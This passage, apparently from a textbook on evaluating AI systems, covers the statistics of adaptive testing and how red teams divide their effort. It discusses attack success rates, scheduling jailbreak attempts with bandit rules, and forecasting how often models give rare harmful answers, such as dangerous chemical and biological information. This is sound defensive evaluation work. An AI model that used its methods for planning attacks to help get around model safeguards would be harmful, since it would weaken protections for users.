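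Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, use a pilot to deal with a different source of variation: language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Evaluators often run every question the same number of times and average the results. If the model passes a question with probability p, the variance of one attempt is p(1 − p), which is zero when the model always passes or always fails. Each question is in effect its own stratum, and extra attempts are most useful on questions where p is closest to 1/2.

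For 100 questions and an average of 32 attempts each, their method first makes ten pilot attempts at every question. It then divides the other 2,200 attempts among the questions, with at least one for each. The final estimate gives the pilot results a fixed weight of 0.28.

The method uses a prior to avoid treating a question's variance as zero just because all its pilot results were the same. If a model passes all four pilot attempts at a question, the measured variance is zero, and the question would get no further attempts. With a uniform prior over pass rates, the expected variance is 0.12, compared with 0.21 for a question with two passes in four, so the first question gets about three quarters as many further attempts as the second. Shen and colleagues also learn the prior from the pilot results of all the questions together. If the model always passes or always fails most of the questions,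 four passes out of four are stronger evidence that it always passes this one.

They tested the method on 107 model-benchmark pairs. The table gives the variance of the estimated score as a percentage of the variance with equal numbers of attempts.

| Average attempts per question | Full knowledge | Plug-in rule | Same prior for every question, no pooling | Prior learned from all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
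| 8 | 40.7 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 92.6 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| 32 | 39.5 | 91.9 | 74.2 | 73.0 |
| 64 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 67.0 | 66.4 |

The plug-in rule reduced the variance by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even though Shen and colleagues chose its pilot size and weight with hindsight. Their own method reduced it by 12.8% to 33.6%, which is about a fifth of the possible reduction with 8 attempts per question and just over half with 64. Most of the improvement came from having a prior at all, and learning it from the other questions added little. The variance rose in one of the 107 combinations, by at most 2.4%. The model nearly always passed or nearly always failed 96 of the 100 questions in that benchmark, and a short pilot couldn't reliably show which questions varied most.

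A pilot also causes a delay, because the main round can't be planned until the slowest pilot answer is in. Shen and colleagues reduced the delay by starting some main-round attempts early, based on partial results. With 16 or more attempts per question, their method reached the same precision faster than equal allocation, but with 8 attempts it was slower. They timed each run only once and didn't count grading time.

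### A surrogate model that predicts where errors lie

An evaluator can use a surrogate model to adapt her allocation before she grades any answers. Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 and called it active testing. Their method is more likely to select cases for which the surrogate's predictions are uncertain, and it weights the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

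Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted this importance-weighted method to models that write out their answers. It did no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. One cause was that it measured uncertainty word fragment by word fragment, which makes a surrogate seem unsure when it phrases the same answer in different ways. But a measure based on meaning didn't help, so Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the importance weights.

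Suppose a question has only a tenth of the average chance of selection because the surrogate's prediction for it has high confidence. If it is among 100 questions drawn and the tested model fails it, that one failure adds 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate instead of 1. This is the same problem as in Basu's elephants, and it arises whenever the surrogate has high confidence on questions that the tested model tends to fail. Liu and colleagues found that such mismatches were systematic.

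Their own algorithm gives the same weight to all questions in a stratum. First, the surrogate answers every question in the pool ten times. The evaluator groups the ten answers by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy,

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If seven answers agree, two others agree with each other and one stands alone, the semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is zero. The evaluator also records the share of answers in the largest group, here 70%, as a measure of agreement.

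Next, she puts all questions with zero entropy in one stratum and divides the rest into four strata of equal size, from low to high entropy. She then allocates her gradings by the rule

gradings for stratum h ∝ Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75)

where Nₕ is the number of questions in the stratum and pₕ is their average agreement. The square root is a guess at the standard deviation that Neyman's rule requires, and 0.75 is a fixed offset. Finally, she draws questions at random within each stratum and computes the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

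The table applies the rule to 100 gradings and an invented pool of 1,000 questions.

| Stratum | Questions | Average agreement | Proportional split | Rule without the offset | Rule with the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero entropy | 400 | 100% | 40 | 1 | 30 |
| Low entropy | 150 | 90% | 15 | 18 | 16 |
| Medium entropy | 150 | 80% | 15 | 24 | 17 |
| High entropy | 150 | 70% | 15 | 27 | 18 |
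| Highest entropy | 150 | 50% | 15 | 30 | 19 |

Without the offset, the zero-entropy stratum would get only the required minimum of one grading. If the surrogate is wrong about these 400 questions and the tested model fails on 20% of them, this stratum alone would add about 16 points to the standard error with one grading, compared with about 3 points with 30 gradings. Since the square root is never larger than 0.5, the bracket lies between 0.75 and 1.25, so apart from rounding, no question can be more than 1.67 times as likely to be selected as another.

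A bad surrogate, like a wrong guess in Neyman allocation, makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. An evaluator with λ = 1, who cares only about her own prior and trusts the surrogate completely, could set the offset to zero. If she has doubts, a larger offset is safer because it moves the design towards the proportional split.

With 70 gradings, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. To match the precision of uniform sampling, the method needed 15.0% to 28.0% fewer labels (22.9% on average). On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, it needed 144 labels instead of 200.

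Liu and colleagues also tested on MMLU-Redux how much each part of the method contributed. Averaged over budgets of 50 to 800 labels, their rule had 83.7% of the error of uniform sampling. A proportional split over the same strata had 91.4%, and Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations had 82.8%. Stratifying therefore accounted for about half of the gain, and the allocation rule for the other half. With 100 labels, the rule had a lower measured error than the true Neyman allocation (80.7% against 85.7%). This is probably simulation noise, so differences of a few points at a single budget mean little.

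Offsets between 0.5 and 1 gave almost the same average error, but an offset of 5 raised it to 87.6%. Liu and colleagues didn't report results for offsets below 0.5, so it is unclear how much damage a very small offset would do in practice.

The method saves labels but not computing. On MMLU-Redux, the surrogate must generate 30,000 answers to save 56 labels. This is worthwhile if experts must grade each answer, but probably not if running the models is the main expense. Liu and colleagues tested only questions whose answers a program can check, so the method may work less well for open-ended answers such as medical advice.

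### Updating after every result

An evaluator can also choose each test based on all the results so far. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing which slot machine ("one-armed bandit") to play next. In an evaluation, each prompt or stratum corresponds to a slot machine, and the evaluator is trying to gain information instead of money.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate how many prompts a system passes with a probability above some threshold, such as 90%. They start with a prior for each prompt's pass rate and update it after every attempt. If γ is the current probability that a prompt's pass rate is below the threshold, the prompt adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. The most useful attempt is the one expected to reduce this variance the most.

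Suppose a system has passed one prompt four times out of four and another twice out of four. With a uniform prior, the probability γ that the pass rate is below 90% is 0.59 for the first prompt and 0.99 for the second. The second prompt almost certainly falls short, so the next attempt should go to the first. To estimate the average pass rate, an evaluator would instead run the second prompt again, because its outcomes vary more. The evaluator therefore has to decide what to estimate before adapting the tests.

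Several rules can decide which prompt comes next:

- Round-robin allocation goes through the prompts in a fixed order and ignores the results.
- Greedy choice uses the current best estimate of each pass rate to calculate which attempt should reduce the variance most.
- Thompson sampling draws a random pass rate for each prompt from its current distribution and makes the same calculation as if these rates were true. Prompts with few results have widely spread distributions, so the rule sometimes explores them even if their current estimates look unpromising.
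- An upper-confidence-bound rule calculates the highest plausible variance for each prompt and gives more attempts to prompts where this is high.

The last rule keeps little-tested cases from being neglected. Suppose two strata have had no failures, one after 10 tests and the other after 100. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as 26% in the first but only 3% in the second, so the rule gives the first more of the next tests. In their review of related work, Shen and colleagues describe ROBIN-HOOD, which applies such bounds to repeated scores from an AI judge. Red teams use similar rules to choose their next attack.

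Kher and colleagues compared the first three rules. On two benchmarks for AI agents, ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) and GAIA (questions that require web searches), greedy choice needed 43% to 44% fewer attempts than round-robin. On MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers, greedy choice needed less than half as many attempts as round-robin. Thompson sampling was slightly less efficient than greedy choice, so deliberate exploration didn't seem to help much.

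On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, neither adaptive rule saved anything at the main threshold of 95%. The tested model refused nearly every request almost every time, so there were few differences to exploit. At thresholds of 80% or less, greedy choice saved 54% to 84%.

These savings depend on how one measures accuracy. Kher and colleagues compared each estimate with the one they would have reached from all their stored results. By that measure, round-robin's error after ten attempts per prompt was more than three times greedy's on the agent benchmarks. When the estimates were instead compared with a simple count of the prompts whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, round-robin's error was only 2% larger than greedy's on ALFWorld and 11% larger on GAIA. They point out that this count is noisy with 20 stored attempts per prompt, but the size of greedy's advantage remains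 uncertain. The comparison also used only 15 ALFWorld tasks and 27 GAIA questions.

They warn against adapting separately to each system in a comparison, because the systems then get different numbers of attempts at each prompt, and part of the measured difference may come from the allocation. Their joint rule adds up the expected gains for both systems, picks the prompt with the largest total and runs both systems on it. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 attempts per system, the joint rule identified the better system in 84% of runs, against 73% for round-robin. Separate greedy choice did so in 92% of runs, so matched testing was less accurate than separate testing in this simulation. An evaluator may still prefer matched testing, because a developer whose system loses can't complain that its system faced a different test.

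### Choosing the next question by difficulty

Schools have long used computer tests that give harder questions to pupils who answer correctly and easier ones to those who don't. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply this idea to language models. They use item response theory, as tinyBenchmarks does, to estimate the difficulty of each question and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. After each answer, their method updates its estimate of the tested model's ability and picks the question with the highest Fisher information,

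information = a² × p(1 − p)

where a is the question's sharpness and p is the tested model's estimated chance of a correct answer. For equally sharp questions, one with a 50% chance of a correct answer is about five times as informative as one with a 95% chance.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted the difficulties to results from 102 models and tested the method on six others at many checkpoints during their training. They compared it with random questions and with an intermediate version that scored random questions by item response theory. The first pair of rows in the table gives the average error in predicting a model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The second pair gives the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. Lower values are better in both pairs.

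| Measure | Random questions, plain accuracy | Random questions, ability score | Adaptive questions, ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error, 10 questions | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error, 500 questions | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation, 10 questions | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation, 500 questions | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Choosing 500 questions adaptively hardly improved the ranking but halved the fluctuation. It also nearly always avoided questions with wrong answer keys, because strong models do no better on these than weak ones.

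This last feature is also a danger for safety evaluators. If strong and weak models are equally likely to give a dangerous answer to a question, the question has low sharpness and the method will rarely select it. The method produces an ability score, not an unbiased estimate of how often the model fails. Hofmann and colleagues add that the difficulties need regular updates. Questions that no earlier model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't choose well among them when testing a model stronger than all earlier ones.

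### Keeping selection probabilities known

The pilot example showed how adapting to results can bias an estimate. If the evaluator stops testing a stratum after a lucky run of passes, she collects no further results that could correct the overestimate. Bandit rules can also cause bias. Shen and colleagues point out that a Thompson-style rule they tested may give a biased average, because the outcomes influence how often it tests each question.

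An evaluator who chooses prompts adaptively can avoid bias by drawing each one at random, with a probability that she knows and records. The probabilities may depend on earlier results, as long as none is zero. Dividing each result by its probability then keeps the estimate unbiased, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Greedy choice doesn't meet this condition, because it gives one prompt a probability of 1 and all the others 0. But the evaluator could use an adaptive rule for a random 80% of her draws and sample uniformly from the pool for the other 20%. Every prompt then has at least a fifth of its chance under uniform sampling, so no result can count more than five times as much as it would in a simple random sample.

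The smallest probability also limits how precise an interval can be. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) combines automatic scores with human audits of some cases. In its formula, halving the smallest audit probability roughly doubles the width of the part of the interval that depends on the audits.

Bayesian updating doesn't need these weights, but it does need a suitable model of the outcomes. In one of Kher and colleagues' tests, an AI judge gave mostly the highest or the lowest of five possible scores to some answers, while their statistical model assumed that scores had a single peak. Adaptive sampling concentrated on these answers, and the 90% intervals contained the true value in only 13% to 23% of runs. With a more flexible model for the same kind of data, the intervals contained it in 98% to 100% of runs.

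### Intervals that remain valid at any stopping time

An evaluator who watches the results come in may want to stop the test as soon as they look clear. But a 95% confidence interval is meant for a sample size chosen in advance. If she calculates one at ten equally spaced points during the test, all ten will contain the true failure rate only about 81% of the time. If she stops at the first interval that lies below the company's safety limit, a model that exceeds the limit has up to ten opportunities to pass by chance.

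A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the truth together with a stated probability, so she may stop whenever she likes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version for results between 0 and 1. After n independent random draws, the margin on either side of the average is

margin = √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

Here δ is the permitted chance of error, such as 5%, and π is the constant, about 3.14. Each sample size n gets a part δₙ of that chance, and the parts add up to δ over all possible sample sizes.

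Being able to stop at any time widens the margin of error in this version. After 200 gradings, the margin is 19 points, against 10 for a similar formula with a fixed sample size. Both formulas allow for any failure rate, so they are very conservative when failures are rare. If 7% of the 200 answers fail, the usual approximate interval has a margin of only 3.5 points. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes confidence sequences that hold exactly at every sample size from asymptotic ones, which hold only approximately in large samples. Asymptotic sequences are risky for an evaluator who might stop after a handful of failures.

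If she needs to look at the results only a few times, a simpler remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance. With four planned looks, she can use a 98.75% interval at each, which keeps the total chance of error at about 5%. This widens the margin after 200 gradings from 3.5 points to 4.5.

Adaptive sampling may not always be worth the trouble. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which develops confidence sequences for a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark, cites an analysis arguing that uniform sampling may be competitive with it.

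### Cases that look easy

Adaptive rules make few attempts on cases that seem settled, so they can miss failures there. After 100 attempts on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, greedy choice had tried only 26 of them. It kept repeating the same requests to confirm that the model's refusal rate was above 95%. For the other 74, the estimate rested entirely on the prior. Greedy choice needed 400 attempts to reach every request, whereas round-robin needed 100.

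If the aim is to find dangerous behaviour, the evaluator should test every prompt at least once before she starts adapting the allocation. If the pool is too large for that, she should reserve a minimum share of tests for every stratum. The share should depend on how much harm a failure would do as well as how likely it seems. One test per stratum is enough to make an estimate unbiased, but it will usually miss a rare failure. If the model fails on 2% of a stratum, she needs about 150 tests there for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

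## Dividing red-team effort

The red team has 120 hours to divide among the chat window, the documents and the software tools. It wants to find failures so that the developer can fix them, whereas the evaluator who graded 200 prompts wanted to know how often the model fails. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, drew this distinction for ordinary software. A tester should choose unusual inputs that are likely to cause trouble if she wants to find failures, but inputs that resemble typical use if she wants confidence in a program's daily performance. Typical inputs may seldom produce a failure.

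### Why a search gives no failure rate

Suppose the red team finds 12 failures in its 120 hours, or one every ten hours. Nobody can convert that rate into the share of next year's requests that will fail, since a more skilful team might have found 30 failures in the same model. The team also chose many of its requests based on what it had learned from earlier ones, so the inclusion probabilities are unknown and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate cannot be computed.

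Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search optimised to provoke a behaviour can find examples too rare to come up in practice, and can also miss the behaviour by looking in the wrong place.

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals they achieved. According to *Application*, a chapter on red-teaming from Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, the rate has a clear meaning only if the team states which distribution the goals came from, what counted as success and what the attackers were allowed to do. The rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the team counts a goal as achieved when any of K attempts succeeds, the rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 1%, two reports on the same model and attack could therefore give rates of 1% for a single attempt and 98%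 for 392 attempts.

Grading errors also matter more when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and an automatic judge flags 90% of the successes and 5% of the harmless answers. The measured rate will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or about 5.9%, and most of the flagged answers will be false alarms. A person should check them before anyone reports a rate.

### What a clean test proves

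If each random test has a probability p of revealing a failure, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True failure rate | 100 tests | 300 tests | 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when all the tests pass. The evaluator finds the value of p at which all n tests would pass only 5% of the time, and treats higher values as implausible. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), a review of research on software testing, gives the exact bound at 95% confidence as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n unless n is very small, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 200 tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be 1.5%, and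 after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. If a model that passed all 3,000 tests then answers a million similar requests a day, the evaluator can't rule out 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests with no failures.

The bound assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If it misses one failure in five, the bound rises to about 3.75/n.

It also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the uses she cares about. Suppose she grades 22 routine and 178 sensitive prompts from the earlier pool, in which 80% of prompts are routine, and all 200 answers pass. The 3/n rule would give a limit of 1.5%. But 22 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12.7% on routine prompts, so the rate in the whole pool could be about 10%. The limits differ because, as Chen and colleagues describe, a clean test with a disproportionate allocation limits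 an average that weights each category by its number of tests, not its size. With a proportional split of 160 and 40, the 3/n bound holds for the pool as well.

Repeating old attacks without success gives no such bound, because the developer may have fixed exactly those cases. Hamlet and Taylor similarly argue that tests aimed at particular faults lose their significance once programmers have corrected those faults.

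### Breadth and depth

Stanford AIMS Lab compares two ways to spend 50 hours. Fifty testers could each spend an hour trying many kinds of attack, or five experts could each spend ten hours on a single kind. The large group covers more of the ways a model might fail. The experts produce harder tests, which can reveal differences between models that pass all the easy ones.

Which is better depends on how quickly the work produces results. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three routes contains one serious weakness, and that an hour of work on a route has a 3% chance of finding it. The next table gives the expected number of weaknesses found in 120 hours. In the last column, the testers need 30 hours to learn how a route works before they can find its weakness.

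| Division of 120 hours | Search can succeed at once | Search needs 30 hours of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All on one route | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 60 hours on each of two routes | 1.68 | 1.20 |
| 40 hours on each of three routes | 2.11 | 0.79 |

If the routes need no preparation, spreading the team over all three is clearly better than concentrating on fewer, because after 40 hours on a route the team has probably found the weakness. This plan becomes the worst one when each route needs 30 hours of preparation, since only ten useful hours remain on each. The best plan is then to leave one route out completely, and the team should state in its report that it did not test that route.

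Stanford AIMS Lab recommends writing a test specification before red-teaming starts that lists the categories of attack, the minimum number of tests for each, the range of difficulty and the scoring rules. The tests should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses to discuss any sensitive subject would look very robust, even though it would be useless to many of its users.

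### Random tests or tests in every category

Software engineers have long argued over whether to spread tests across categories. In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into categories and tests at least one from each. In random testing, she draws inputs from the whole range, regardless of category. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, reported simulations suggesting that random testing may often be more cost-effective. Most people had expected partition testing to be much better, because it uses what the tester knows about the program.

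In their simulations, as Hamlet and Taylor describe them, the tester ran one test in each of 25 or 50 categories. Each category had a 2% chance of being one where almost all inputs caused failures; otherwise, less than 5% of its inputs did. It took 32 random tests to match one test in each of 25 categories. A tester should therefore test at random if devising the categories would take longer than running seven extra tests.

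Hamlet and Taylor suspected that something in the model put partition testing at an unfair disadvantage. They varied the number of categories, the failure rates and the number of tests per category, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. This figure fell to 77% when they made the failure-prone categories less likely to be drawn at random. In their simplest model, the most favourable case for partition testing has as many categories as tests, and every input in one category fails while no others do. With 1,000 equally common categories, one test in each is then certain to find the failure, while 1,000 random tests find it 63% of the time.

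They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by putting more tests where failures are likely. For example, suppose the model fails on only ten of the 10,000 prompts in the pool, and the evaluator has 200 tests. The table gives her chance of finding at least one failure, calculated as if the same prompt could come up twice.

| Tests (routine/sensitive) | All ten failures are sensitive | All ten failures are routine |
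|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole pool | 18% | 18% |
| 160/40 (proportional) | 18% | 18% |
| 100/100 | 39% | 12% |
| 20/180 | 59% | 2% |

Dividing the pool into categories barely improves the chance of success here if each category gets tests in proportion to its size. Moving tests to the sensitive prompts more than triples that chance if the evaluator is right about where the failures are, but nearly eliminates it if she is wrong.

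Chen and Yu proved in the 1990s that the proportional split is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are, and later that no other split has this property for every program. For the first result, they compared the chances that all n tests pass. Under random testing, this chance is the nth power of the categories' average pass rate, weighted by size. Under a proportional split, it is the nth power of the weighted geometric mean of the same pass rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average with the same weights, so the proportional split is never more likely to miss every failure.

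Exact proportions are often impossible because each category must get a whole number of tests. Chen and colleagues suggest giving every category one test, then giving each further test to the category with the smallest share of its inputs tested so far. With 20 tests and categories of 8,000, 1,900 and 100 prompts, the categories get 15, 4 and 1 tests. When failures are few, this rule maximises the expected number found in the worst case, where they all lie in the category with the smallest share tested. This guarantee is robust in the same sense as before, but Chen and colleagues advise testers with good information about likely failures to consider other splits.

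### When nobody knows which category fails

The early comparisons treated the failure rate of each category as known. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, showed that treating uncertain rates this way systematically favours random testing over partition testing.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A red team has time for ten tests and has listed ten equally common kinds of request. It thinks each kind independently has a 10% chance of being completely unprotected, in which case every test of it would reveal a failure, and that the model otherwise handles that kind perfectly. One test of each kind finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Ten tests of randomly chosen kinds find one with probability 49%, because some repeat a kind already tested and so reveal nothing new. If the team had assumed a known failure rate of 10% for every kind, it would have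 calculated 65% for both plans and seen no reason to spread its tests.

This is probably closer to a red team's position than the older simulations are. The team often suspects that a whole category may lack protection but doesn't know which one. If failures within a category are scattered, however, the team learns little about the category from one test, and spreading tests across categories has less of an advantage.

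Gaining confidence by spreading tests across categories also takes many tests. About 300 random tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the overall failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% in every one of 20 categories, an evaluator would need about 600 tests without a failure in each, or 12,000 in total. Hamlet and Taylor call this kind of problem "divide and founder". They still regard partition testing as the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that random tests would never reveal them.

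A team can also start broadly and concentrate its effort later. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) proposes starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones when these are expected to find more errors per unit of time. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated red team that first probes each model and then adapts where its effort goes. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports the share of harmful requests that succeeded within five attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without past data, the share was 19% when attacks were tried in random order and 64% with Thompson sampling. With a fixed ranking of attacks based on past results, it was 77%, but fell to 19% when the researchers added a defence.

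The attackers' past successes are thus very useful until the system changes, which is another reason to reserve some tests for every category.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even a well-spread test may find no failures because it is far smaller than the system's later use. Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures from tests in which none occurred. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a request that produced a safe answer may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. They call this probability the request's elicitation probability. A few requests with unusually high elicitation probabilities often account for much of the risk.

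Their method has the following steps:

1. Draw a random sample of requests, for example 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a larger deployment.

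The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. The highest scores from many distributions approximately follow such a line. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies −ln p for the worst request by the same factor.

Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, it will reach 6.1 (p of about 0.2%) for the worst request in 10,000 and 4.1 (about 1.7%) for the worst in 100,000. A developer who saw only safe answers in the test could therefore expect at least one of the next 100,000 requests to have a chance of about 1.7% or more of eliciting an unsafe answer.

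Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests to several Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72%.

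The forecast depends on only ten requests, so a different sample could change it. For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of a particular harmful text, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful answers. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. The method therefore accounts for the difference in scale between a test and a deployment, but not for a change in what users ask or an attacker who adapts to the model.

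They also used forecasts to allocate a red team's computing budget. An automated team could generate many requests with a cheap model, or fewer with a better model that cost 10 to 100 times as much per request. After trying between 100 and 1,000 requests from each, the team predicted which option would find the request with the higher elicitation probability. Over 223 combinations of budget and cost, the forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was most often better. When the two options' actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

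An improvement of nine percentage points is modest, though many of the wrong choices made little difference because the options were almost equally good. The forecasts also tended to overestimate the probabilities in this experiment, by more the further they extrapolated. A team could reasonably use them to choose between two tools when their forecasts are far apart, and divide its budget between the tools when the forecasts are close.

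### Estimating a very small probability

The forecasting method needs good estimates of small probabilities, which take many answers to obtain by repeated sampling. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, 500 ordinary answers have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. The method draws answers from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy.

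In an idealised example, the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of them is 1,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original. Among 500 answers, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is (50/1,000)/500, or one in 10,000. The evaluator can search for failures and still estimate their rate because she knows the probability of every answer she draws. As with the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, the weights make the average correct as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

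The savings are smaller in practice because the weights vary. On tests of misuse and other unwanted behaviour, the estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match those from ordinary repetition. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

Their results also show that taking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request. With 10,000 answers per request, the Llama model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and the Qwen model to 63.9%. These higher figures count any success in 10,000 attempts, so they are not failure rates for ordinary use.

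Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator who estimates this probability very precisely for one wording may therefore learn little about it for the other wordings people will use. With a fixed budget, she should probably test more wordings and accept a rougher estimate for each.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, with good results. Because they split the rewordings at random, most of the underlying requests must have had versions in both parts, which makes the test easier than predicting the risk of entirely new requests. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates will be too low if the automatic judge misses harmful answers. The experiments did not cover long conversations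 or models that reason step by step before answering.

### An attacker who chooses the target

The methods above treat requests as random draws from a distribution. An attacker may instead look for whatever the red team has neglected. Suppose the team can test only one of two weak points before the release, the software tools or the chat window, and the developer completely repairs whichever one it tests. An attack through unrepaired tools would cause 3 units of harm, and one through an unrepaired chat window would cause 1. The attacker chooses one target without knowing which one the team tested.

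If the team tests the tools with probability q, an attack on them causes an expected loss of 3(1 − q). An attack on the chat window causes an expected loss of q, because it succeeds only if the team tested the tools. The larger of these losses is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 3/4. The last column of the table assumes the team thinks there is a 90% chance of an attack on the tools and a 10% chance of one on the chat window.

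| Plan | Loss if tools attacked | Loss if chat window attacked | Worst case | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always test the chat window | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Always test the tools | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Test the tools three times in four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The lottery lowers the worst-case loss from 1 to 0.75, but raises the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.75. With the λ-weighted score, always testing the tools gives a loss of 0.1λ + (1 − λ), or 1 − 0.9λ. The lottery always gives 0.75, so it is better only if λ is below 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28. A lottery that tests the tools more often than three times in four has the same threshold, since its weighted loss lies between the losses of these two plans. The team should therefore use a lottery here only if it puts most of the weight on the worst-case loss.

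The advantage shrinks when tests are unreliable. If a test finds the weakness only 80% of the time, the best lottery tests the tools seven times in eight and has a worst-case loss of 0.9, while always testing the tools still has a worst-case loss of 1.

The best lottery may also leave out a weak point. Suppose the team adds the documents, where an attack would cause 2 units of harm. It should then test the tools 60% of the time and the documents 40% of the time, and never test the chat window. The worst-case loss is 1.2, compared with 2 if the team always tests the tools. An attack on the untested chat window would cause only 1 unit of harm, so an attacker would do better to target the tools or the documents.

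A team that can divide its time may not need a lottery. In the example with two weak points, suppose the chance of finding a weakness rises in proportion to the hours spent on it and reaches certainty at 120. Spending 90 hours on the tools and 30 on the chat window then gives the same worst-case loss as the lottery, 0.75. If the early hours are the most productive, a fixed division does better than the lottery. A lottery is most useful when half a test is worth very little, for example because the testers need a long time to prepare.

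Drawing lots also works only if the attacker doesn't know the result. If he learns which weak point the team tested, he will attack the other one. Three times in four he will cause 1 unit of harm through the chat window, and once in four he will cause 3 units through the tools, for an average of 1.5. Always testing the tools would limit the harm to 1 unit, so a team that can't keep its choice secret should not draw lots.

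## Randomising people, tasks and live requests

Human uplift studies compare how people perform with and without AI. They can test whether anybody could follow a model's dangerous instructions, whereas red teaming can only show that the model gives them out. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. Fifteen of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised trials, and the median number of participants was 110. A trial of that size, with 55 people in each group and success rates near 50%, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

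Researchers can learn more from a small trial by choosing carefully what to randomise. They can randomise access to AI by person, task, team or site, and a company can also randomise which model handles each live request.

### Persons or tasks

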